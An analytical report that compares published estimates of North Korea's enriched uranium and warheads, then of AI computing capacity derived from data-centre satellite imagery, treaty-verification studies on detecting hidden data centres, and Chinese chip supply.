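Before state media published pictures of the centrifuge halls in September 2024, analysts did not agree on the programme's order of magnitude. Park's 2023 estimate ranged from 2,000 to 14,500 centrifuges, a ratio of more than 7. VERTIC's estimate for the end of that year had nearly the same ratio. It covered several scenarios, and the evidence could not rule out those with few centrifuges.

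After the photographs, VERTIC kept only one set of scenarios. It also raised the number of centrifuges per square metre in the newer halls, and settled on 10,000–13,000 in total. If the older halls made 215 kg a year, as VERTIC estimates, new production explains only part of the change between its two bands:

| | Lower end | Middle | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published for the end of 2023 | 280 kg | 1,190 kg | 2,100 kg |
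| With two more years of production | 710 kg | 1,620 kg | 2,530 kg |
| Published for the end of 2025 | 1,800 kg | 2,200 kg | 2,600 kg |

The lower end rose by 1,090 kg more than new production would explain, and the upper end by only 70 kg more. The photographs therefore narrowed the band almost entirely by ruling out the low scenarios, which raised the middle.

Other estimates also rose. NK News reported in April 2025 that Albright's institute estimated output at about 180 kg a year, rising to 215–230 kg once the Kangson annex was fully running. The higher figures were more than 50 per cent above the previous estimate. In July 2026, Voice of America's Korean-language article on North Korea's growing arsenal, *핵물질 증산에 커지는 북한 핵무기고*, quoted Albright's rough median of 2,200 kg of weapon-grade uranium for the end of 2025, exactly the middle of VERTIC's band. VERTIC analyst Grant Christopher gave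 a total of about 2,100 kg in Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*.

The estimates converged partly because the stockpile grew. At 175 kg a year, Hecker's estimate would have reached 1,475–1,825 kg by the end of 2025, which just overlaps VERTIC's band. The old disagreement of several hundred kilograms remains, but it is now a smaller share of the total.

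### Assumptions that still matter most

VERTIC's latest band is probably too narrow. Its high-to-low ratio is only 1.4, but the ratios for the number of machines (1.3) and for SWU per machine (about 1.27, from a range of 3.7–4.7) multiply to about 1.65, before any uncertainty about operating time. The band is also worded as "up to", so it estimates what the plants could have produced.

The photographs show how many machines stood in the halls in 2024 and 2025, but not when they started running. CNS dates the main hall at Kangson to 2003, whereas Albright assumes the second plant began operating between 2006 and 2010. At CNS's rate of 73 kg a year, a start in 2010 instead of 2004 would reduce the stock by about 440 kg.

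Aluminium rotors are less likely, but if the centrifuges had them and each produced 1 SWU a year, the figure in the middle of VERTIC's band would fall from 2,200 kg to roughly 520 kg.

Analysts also do not know where the uranium is enriched to weapon grade. Hecker thought that Yongbyon made 3.5 per cent uranium and that another plant enriched it in steps to 20, 60 and 90 per cent. Christopher told VOA that the last stage might take place in an undisclosed plant with only 600–700 centrifuges. A plant that small could handle the output of the older halls. Going from 20 to 90 per cent takes about 10 SWU per kilogram if the tails contain 3.5 per cent uranium-235 and return to an earlier stage. At 4.2 SWU a year each, 650 centrifuges could enrich about 260 kg a year to 90 per cent.

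Finishing the enrichment of the 375 kg of HEU a year that VERTIC now estimates for the whole country would take about 940 centrifuges. If North Korea has not enlarged the undisclosed plant, HEU output could lag behind the capacity of the new halls, and satellite images of those halls would not show the gap.

### From kilograms to warheads

Uncertainty about weapon designs makes warhead estimates wider than the material estimates behind them. At the amounts Hecker considers reasonable, 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU per weapon, the low and high ends of his inventories would give

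25 ÷ 5 + 600 ÷ 25 = 29 weapons

48 ÷ 5 + 950 ÷ 25 ≈ 48 weapons

He nevertheless gave a range of 20 to 60 weapons, with 45 most likely. To make 60 weapons from the larger inventories, North Korea would have to use only about 19 kg in each HEU weapon. To make as few as 20 from the smaller ones, it would have to use about 40 kg. The top of the weapons range is three times the bottom, a much higher ratio than for either material.

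Hecker rejected a much higher estimate from RAND and South Korea's Asan Institute, which gave 67 to 116 weapons in 2021 and 151 to 242 by 2027, an increase of 12 to 18 a year. He thought the rate was closer to six. The amount of HEU assumed per weapon could explain much of this gap. If each weapon used 15 kg, Hecker's inventories would be enough for 45 to 73 weapons, which reaches the lower part of the RAND/Asan range. His estimate of 175 kg a year would add almost 12 weapons annually. The upper part of the range would still require much more HEU than he thought North Korea had.

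Albright's calculation depends on how much material is unavailable for finished weapons. He removes 30 per cent of the uranium and 20 per cent of the plutonium for processing losses, scrap, reserves and material still moving through the factories. He then assumes 15–25 kg of uranium per weapon, and plutonium amounts that peak at about 3.5 kg. With 20 kg of uranium or 4 kg of plutonium per weapon, his medians for 2022 would give

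1,770 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 63 × 0.8 ÷ 4 ≈ 75 weapons

Material used in nuclear tests reduces this slightly, and his published median is 72. Without the 30 and 20 per cent reductions, the result would be 104.

All of this assumes simple fission weapons that contain either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), but not both. Thermonuclear weapons usually need more uranium, and composite weapons contain both materials. When Albright averaged three possible arsenals, he got about 45 weapons, with a range of 35 to 65. Hecker had reached the same central number from less than half as much HEU. Similar warhead counts are therefore weak evidence that two analysts agree on the amount of material.

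| Estimate | As of | Weapons | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker, in 38 North | End of 2020 | 20–60 | 3.0 |
| RAND/Asan, in 38 North | 2021 | 67–116 | 1.7 |
| Albright, simple weapons only | End of 2022 | 55–95 | 1.7 |
| Albright, average of three arsenals | End of 2022 | 35–65 | 1.9 |
| Albright, in VOA | End of 2025 | 60–70 (median only) | – |
| SIPRI, in Kristensen and Korda | January 2026 | about 60 assembled | – |

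Albright writes that the uncertainty in his institute's estimates has grown dramatically over the past 15 years. The width of the range grew from eight weapons for 2005 (5–13) to forty for 2022 (55–95), but the relative uncertainty fell, with the ratio of the upper bound to the lower dropping from 2.6 to 1.7. He has also published two different estimates for the end of 2017, 30–55 weapons in one paper and 26–44 in another (he attributes the range mainly to enrichment capacity).

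The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean government think tank, has published a much higher figure. Its researcher Lee Sang-kyu put the arsenal at 127–150 weapons in November 2025, including 115–131 that use uranium, according to Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. If North Korea had made 2,200 kg of weapon-grade uranium by then and used all of it, each uranium weapon would contain only 17–19 kg. That is technically possible, but it leaves nothing for losses, reserves or unfinished weapons, so Lee's estimate is more believable as a ceiling than as a count of finished weapons. The top of his range is only 1.2 times the bottom, although it depends on the same uncertain assumptions about production and weapon designs as other estimates.

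### Do SIPRI's 90 warheads include the 60?

In SIPRI's 2026 figures, Kristensen and Korda write that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. The 90 includes the 60, though the figures are easy to misread. A note to their table says that the country might have produced enough material for at least 90 but has probably "assembled fewer warheads, perhaps c. 60". Vitaly Fedchenko, a SIPRI researcher, confirmed to VOA that 90 is the total and said that the figure of 60 is deliberately lower. DW correctly reported the figures as 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more.

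The words "at least" are harder to justify, because 90 weapons fits the yearbook's appendix better as a high estimate than as a minimum. Forty kilograms of plutonium would be enough for eight weapons at 5 kg each, so the other 82 would have to use HEU. At 25 kg of HEU each, they would need 2,050 kg, more than the upper end of the appendix's range of 330–1,860 kg. At 15 kg each, they would need 1,230 kg, which is still above the middle of the range.

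SIPRI's estimates have also risen faster than production can explain. *North Korean nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2023) gave about 30 assembled weapons and material for 50–70 as of January 2023. *North Korea has added 20 nukes to arsenal since last year* (Sokolin 2024) reported SIPRI's figures for a year later as 50 assembled weapons and material for up to 90. Albright thinks North Korea could make only three to five weapons a year in about 2023, so most of the increase of 20 assembled weapons was probably a reassessment of earlier production or assembly.

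### Repeated figures that look like confirmation

Many of the published warhead totals are not independent of one another. Kristensen and Korda note that their SIPRI tables summarise work they also publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Arms Control Association's figure of about 60 warheads comes from the Federation, so it is not a separate estimate from SIPRI's.

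In August 2026, President Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue* (2026) found this generally in line with the *Bulletin*'s and SIPRI's figures. According to Financial News' *Ministry of Unification Says North Korea Has 50 to 60 Nuclear Weapons* (2026), South Korea's Unification Ministry said it had already received reports of 50 to 60 weapons through international organisations. A number as exact as 57 might come from American intelligence, but Trump's statement alone does not show that. The ministry may simply be repeating the published range.

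A South Korean statement about North Korea's highly enriched uranium shows how a public estimate can be mistaken for intelligence. In September 2025, South Korea's unification minister said that intelligence agencies put the stock at up to 2,000 kg, AFP's *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025) reported. Officials later said the figure came from civilian experts, according to Particle News' *Kim Reasserts Nuclear Priority as Seoul Warns of 2,000 Kg HEU*.

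The same article converts the stock into warheads at roughly 42 kg of HEU each, which it calls an IAEA benchmark. That figure is probably for 60 per cent enriched uranium, the level Iran has reached, since 42 kg of it contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Only about 28 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium contains the same amount. The mistake of using 42 kg instead of 28 kg reduces the result from 71 warheads to 48.

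Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Nuclear Weapons Development Literature Review* (2024) avoids counting the same estimate twice by including only original, independent assessments. But original estimates can still share inputs. Albright's and VERTIC's figures of about 2,200 kg both relied on the same state photographs.

### Estimates that later evidence tested

North Korea's 2008 declaration offers a partial test of the plutonium method. In February 2007, Albright's institute estimated that the country held 28–50 kg of separated plutonium after its first nuclear test. The declared amount was 30–32 kg, according to Albright, who combined accounts from two sources. This was near the bottom of the estimated range.

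Albright attributes up to 10 kg of the difference from the upper end to the reactor running less well than expected in 2002–2005. Another 8–10 kg of the difference was the most that North Korea might have hidden before 1992. This is a weak test, because nobody verified the declaration and the band was wide enough to fit many answers. Still, it suggests that analysts can overestimate production by assuming that a plant runs well, and the same risk applies to the centrifuge halls.

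China is a better example of how new information can move an estimate outside its old band. In its 2010 report, the International Panel estimated China's military plutonium at 1.8 ± 0.5 tonnes. In 2017 Hui Zhang reconstructed the country's production from newly available Chinese sources, and the panel now gives 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes. The old band ended at 2.3 tonnes, where the new one begins. Better knowledge of how the plants had run changed the HEU estimate, now 14 ± 3 tonnes, proportionally less.

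The size of France's HEU stockpile is still disputed. The panel lists 25 ± 6 tonnes, but its notes cite a 2014 analysis that gives between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 tonnes. That analysis found that the Pierrelatte enrichment plant might have had a smaller capacity and a much shorter effective operating period than earlier researchers had assumed. The panel's error band does not overlap with those from 2014, even though France is far more open than North Korea and stopped making HEU in 1996.

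The panel's figures show that plutonium bands are not always narrower than HEU bands:

| Country | Plutonium for weapons | Upper ÷ lower | HEU for weapons | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 80–96 t | 1.2 | 552–792 t | 1.4 |
| China | 2.3–3.5 t | 1.5 | 11–17 t | 1.5 |
| France | 5–7 t | 1.4 | 19–31 t | 1.6 |
| Pakistan | 0.41–0.83 t | 2.0 | 3.9–7.1 t | 1.8 |
| North Korea | about 0.04 t | – | 0.33–1.86 t | 5.6 |

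North Korea's HEU band is by far the widest. Conditions for estimating its plutonium are unusually good because it has only one small production reactor, inspectors have visited, it has made a declaration, and commercial satellite images have been available since 2001. Pakistan, which has four production reactors and has never made a comparable declaration, has a slightly wider band for plutonium than for HEU.

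During the Cold War, American analysts could estimate Soviet plutonium without reconstructing the history of each reactor. Reprocessing spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that hardly reacts with anything and has a half-life of almost 11 years. The analysts measured the amount in the atmosphere, subtracted known releases from other countries and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union. The result indicated how much spent fuel the Soviet Union had reprocessed, but not how much of the plutonium was for weapons. Russia has never published a total for its military plutonium, so nobody outside the government can check how accurate these estimates were. A plant as small as Yongbyon's would hardly affect the worldwide amount of krypton-85, although a detector close downwind might detect the gas while the plant was reprocessing fuel.

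Even a government with full access to its own plants cannot account for all its plutonium. The US Department of Energy's records up to September 1994 show 111.4 tonnes made or acquired, and an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes between the amount in the books and the amount that staff could account for. Measurement errors, material stuck in equipment and overestimated production can all cause such a difference, so it does not mean that anyone stole the material. The difference is 2.5 per cent of the total, but about 70 times North Korea's plutonium stock. Albright estimates that North Korea had separated 63 kg by 2022, plus or minus 7 kg. An error of 2.5 per cent in that estimate would be only 1.6 kg.

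## Estimating computing capacity from data-centre power and imagery

A large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity and gives off almost all of it as heat. Its cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers use. They then work out how many chips that power could run, how fast those chips could compute, and how many operations they would perform over a given period.

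### From cooling units to operations

Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes estimates for about 100 AI data centres. These formulas follow Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

peak FLOP/s = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

Multiplying the peak rate by utilisation and by the time in use then gives the number of operations.

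IT power is the power that the computing equipment needs. The first formula divides by a cooling overhead because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that the whole site needs 1.2 times as much electricity as the computing equipment at peak if the owner is a very large cloud company such as Google, and 1.4 times as much for other owners. An analyst who mistook whole-site power for IT power would therefore overestimate the number of chips by 20 to 40 per cent.

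The power per installed chip includes the chip's share of the other processors, memory and network equipment. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assume that a server needs about twice as much power as its AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, which is about 1.4 kW per chip.

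Newer chips need more power. A second Memphis site opened with about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per processor, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be the power of the servers alone and adds 14 per cent for the rest of the IT equipment, which brings the figure to 2.2 kW per processor.

Peak speed depends on the number format as well as the chip, because chips compute faster with less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues use the speed for 16-bit numbers, which is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for an H100. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit numbers, which is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the same chip. Two estimates for one site can therefore differ by a factor of two even if the analysts agree about the hardware. To compare different chips, Epoch AI expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents,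 the number of H100s that would have the same 8-bit peak speed.

### A 100 MW data centre over one year

At 1.4–2 kW per installed chip, 100 MW of IT power can supply about 50,000–70,000 chips. If the site has 60,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, and they run all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform

60,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

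The 40 per cent is an assumption. It may be too high for Chinese chips, which Pilz and colleagues say may fall short of their theoretical speed because their software is less mature.

Assuming that the chips run all year is also optimistic. Epoch AI says data centres typically average 60–80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If the chips were in use for that share of the year, the site would perform 4.5–6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

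The type of chip makes a larger difference. The next table shows computing capacity per unit of IT power at five sites, based on Epoch AI's estimates, and what each ratio would give for a 100 MW site, again with 40 per cent utilisation all year. The figures for Wuhu and Lake Mariner are from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and those for Horinger are from its *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per MW | Operations a year from 100 MW |
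|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | Three Huawei types and Nvidia H20 | 270 | 3.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 480 | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 720 | 9.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | Nvidia GB200 | 1,160 | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

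Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects the estimate. The range for IT power reflects Epoch AI's stated error for a single site.

| Assumption | Range | Operations a year | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Wuhu's mixture to TPU v7 | 3.4–17.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.2 |
| IT power | 71–140 MW | 5.4–10.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30–50 per cent | 5.7–9.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 |
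| Share of time in use | 60–80 per cent | 4.5–6.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 |

Utilisation would have to range from 15 to 78 per cent to matter as much as the type of chip. If an analyst already knows the chip type, IT power is the largest remaining uncertainty.

New chips can also make a site's computing capacity grow much faster than its power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that by 2028 this Nebraska site will have 1.7 times as much IT power as in September 2026, but 4.5 times as much computing capacity.

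### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed that the buildings there were Amazon's by comparing them with one of the company's data centres in Indiana. They generally distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, though in China the substation is often inside a building.

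Public documents can provide details that images do not. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup capacity to cover the site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly install much less, so an estimate based only on generators could be far too low.

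To estimate cooling capacity, Epoch AI uses each unit's type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products. At Google's Omaha site, its researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so

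144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The model is not always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77–118 per cent of that figure. But the largest error was originally higher, and the researchers then adjusted the model using the same reference figures. The range therefore shows how well the model fits sites they already knew about, and its errors at new sites could be larger.

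Epoch AI's more cautious estimate is that four out of five IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the figure is 100 MW, there is a four in five chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. They later learned that the equipment was a different kind of cooler, which removes less heat.

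Combining several sources gives a better estimate. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. However, other researchers may struggle to reproduce Epoch AI's results from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

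### Colossus 2 and its 946 MW

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the second Memphis site, as the largest operating AI data centre, with about 946 MW of IT power. SpaceX's filing describes three groups of chips at the site:

| Operating by | Chips added | Server power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | more than 400 MW |

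These total about 830 MW. Adding 14 per cent for the other IT equipment gives 946 MW, so the figure comes from the company's own disclosure.

Epoch AI used satellite images mainly to check the disclosure and to date each stage. The filing called the third group the "next phase of expansion". By June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough electricity for about 900 MW, so Epoch AI concluded that the expansion was complete. Both figures are within about 10 per cent of 946 MW, so the site could have supported nearly all of the chips, but this does not prove that the chips were there. In September 2025 the site already had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but Epoch AI counted no working chips until October, when the gas turbines seemed to be connected.

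The 440,000 chips are equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Running all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. If they ran for only 60–80 per cent of the year, the total would be 0.8–1.1 × 10<sup>28</sup>.

By 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, in first place with 1,037 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 back in first place with 1,246 MW. An estimate for a site that is still growing can be out of date within weeks, so it needs a date as well as an error band.

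Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 can also be compared with disclosed figures. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 340 MW and about 230,000 chips. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, which was about to rent the whole site, announced that the site had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. The figures agree well, but this is not an independent test, because Epoch AI had based its chip count on earlier statements by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

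The same site shows why analysts should not rely on a single kind of evidence. The market-research firm Cleanview cites a utility document from May 2025 showing that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW. Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at that time as 278 MW. An estimate based on grid supply alone would have missed almost half of that, because the site also had its own generators.

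The cooling equipment could also have been misleading. In September 2025, while workers were replacing chillers with cooling towers, Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November. Most likely, the chips were there throughout but some temporarily could not run.

### How much of the world's capacity the datasets cover

Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The coverage is also very uneven.

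| Chips or owner | Share covered by the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37 per cent |
| Google's own chips (TPUs) | less than 4 per cent |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for the Chinese market | less than 1.5 per cent |
| Nvidia H20, made for the Chinese market | none confirmed |
| Meta | 43 per cent |
| Microsoft | 14–25 per cent |
| ByteDance | 3 per cent |
| Tencent | none confirmed |

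The last four rows compare the number of chips that Pilz and colleagues found with public reports of how many each company owned, and those reports are themselves uncertain.

Coverage seems no worse for China as a whole than elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with an estimate by the market-research firm IDC and found that their data covered 10–20 per cent of the country's 16-bit performance in each year from 2020 to 2024. But the information about each Chinese system is much less detailed. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and sometimes give a total speed without the number format. Some combine several campuses into one figure, while others count server racks, which analysts cannot easily convert into chip counts. In 2022, China also stopped submitting systems to the Top500, an international list of supercomputers.

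Changes in coverage can look like changes in capacity. Between 2023 and 2024, the computing performance of Chinese systems in the dataset grew by a factor of 3.5, while IDC's estimate for China grew by a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of about two came from the researchers finding a larger share of the systems.

Epoch AI's newer database of data centres covers more. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30–78 per cent. That interval implies a world total of 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity in the database. Epoch AI calculates this coverage from estimates of chip sales, so the images alone do not show how much is missing. Most sites in the database are in the United States, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites in other countries to make the coverage more balanced.

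### The evidence for Chinese sites

Epoch AI judged from images whether each building at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia was running. Satellites often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI treated these traces as signs of operation, along with parked cars and condensed vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. The missing vapour alone would have been weak evidence that the building was not running, as it is at a reactor. In May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

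Epoch AI had to make further assumptions to convert power into computing capacity. It lists the site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The computing figure is reduced to account for empty racks, based on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the wider Horinger area were in use. If Huawei had filled every rack at the site, the site's capacity would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

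According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power, using the 946 MW estimate. An analyst who knew only the two sites' power and assumed they used similar chips would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu shows how much can depend on the assumed chips. On 6 November 2026 it changed as follows:

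| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 199 MW | 197 MW |
| Chips | 100,700 Ascend 910C | 172,800 chips of four types |
| H100-equivalents | 97,000 | 53,000 |

The estimated computing capacity fell by 45 per cent, although the estimated power hardly changed and the estimated number of chips rose. Nearly half of the chips in the new estimate are Nvidia H20s, which are much slower than H100s. No image of the buildings could have revealed which chips were inside. The size of the revision also shows that Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 covers the error in power but not the whole error in computing capacity.

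There is even less evidence about a 221 MW site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* bases its timeline on images, the cooling model, and the availability and efficiency of chips. Unlike the pages for the two Memphis sites, it does not list company disclosures as a basis. Epoch AI first listed the data-centre company VNET as the chips' owner. In October 2026 it changed this to ByteDance, but marked the change as speculative.

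### Idle chips, shared sites and small sites

Cooling equipment shows how much heat a site could remove. Moving fans and vapour show that some chips are running, but not whether the site is using a third of its capacity or nearly all of it.

Images also cannot show what the chips are computing. The heat could come from training a new model, answering users' questions or unrelated work. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but the images do not show how they divide the capacity. The size of a site is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also trained models on chips at several campuses, so a run can be larger than a single site would allow.

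Smaller data centres are easier to miss, and Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. Some large buildings also lack the usual outward signs. For example, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips need more power in the same space.

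### Detecting undeclared data centres

Most sites in these datasets belong to companies that do not try to hide them. Studies of possible international agreements on AI examine whether a state could build a large data centre in secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring power grids and off-grid generators, because 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. It estimates that only about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, so inspectors would have a manageable number of known sites to rule out. But a state could generate the power secretly. Some military ship reactors already produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

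The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, as the study assumes, the same computing capacity would need about 32 MW after three years. Pilz and colleagues found a slower improvement in leading AI supercomputers, by a factor of 1.34 a year, which would give 54 MW. A search limited to sites above 100 MW would miss a data centre of either size.

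*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite and infrared images with news reports, social media posts and records from companies that supply data-centre equipment. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites, and could also check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Inspections would help with the main weakness of images, which is that underground data centres can look like other underground construction from above.

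The most detailed recent study, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), examines a less likely place to hide a data centre, the seabed. It assumes an undeclared facility with the capacity of 100,000 H100s and a power demand of 150–200 MW, and a state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

They conclude that thermal images would probably not reveal the facility once it was running, except in shallow or calm water, because the sea would dilute the heat. Underwater microphones might detect it from nearby, but analysts could easily mistake it for ordinary coastal equipment. Detection would be much more likely during construction, since only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and satellites can track them.

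Maintenance would be another weak point. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs have to be done by hand. Repeated visits by ships to make those repairs would attract attention.

Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building than a facility on the seabed. Either might be easier to detect after completion, but the state could build and maintain it with much less unusual activity. Teague and colleagues give no overall probability of detection for any of these options.

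The visibility of a hidden site also depends on which chips the state can obtain. By Epoch AI's estimates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 72 MW with the Google chips at Lake Mariner, but about 210 MW with the Huawei chips at Horinger. A state limited to the Huawei chips would have to hide almost three times as much power and heat.

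## Estimating computing capacity from chip supply and developers' statements

The data centres that analysts have identified hold only part of a country's chips, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the total for known Chinese clusters as a lower bound. To estimate the whole stock, analysts add up the chips a country makes and buys:

chips held = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled imports − failures and retirements

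An estimate of China's computing capacity should list separately the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips are part of another country's stock and a foreign owner or government can cut off access to them.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025 and estimates every term except failures and retirements. The table is in H100-equivalents, and the row for chips held in China is the sum of the three rows above it.

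| Term | Central estimate | 90 per cent range | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Held in China | 1.8 million | 1.1–3.0 million | 2.6 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

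The range for the total runs from the sum of the individual low ends to the sum of the high ends. That is too wide for a 90 per cent range unless the estimates all err in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range would be closer to 2.2–4.0 million.

### Legal imports and the H200 licences

Estimates of legal imports have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue among its chip models, mostly using the company's comments to investors, and then uses prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. For example, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

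H20s make up three-quarters of the roughly 2 million chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal imports, but less than half of the total computing capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 to be slow enough to comply with American export rules, so each one counts as 0.15 of an H100. But its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 for answering users' questions. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates how well H20s can run trained models.

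The legal total became harder to estimate in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100.

A congressional committee published the licensing figures in November, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The figures cover companies in China and companies elsewhere with Chinese parents, so some of the chips may have been meant for other countries. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the approved orders still had the status "not shipped".

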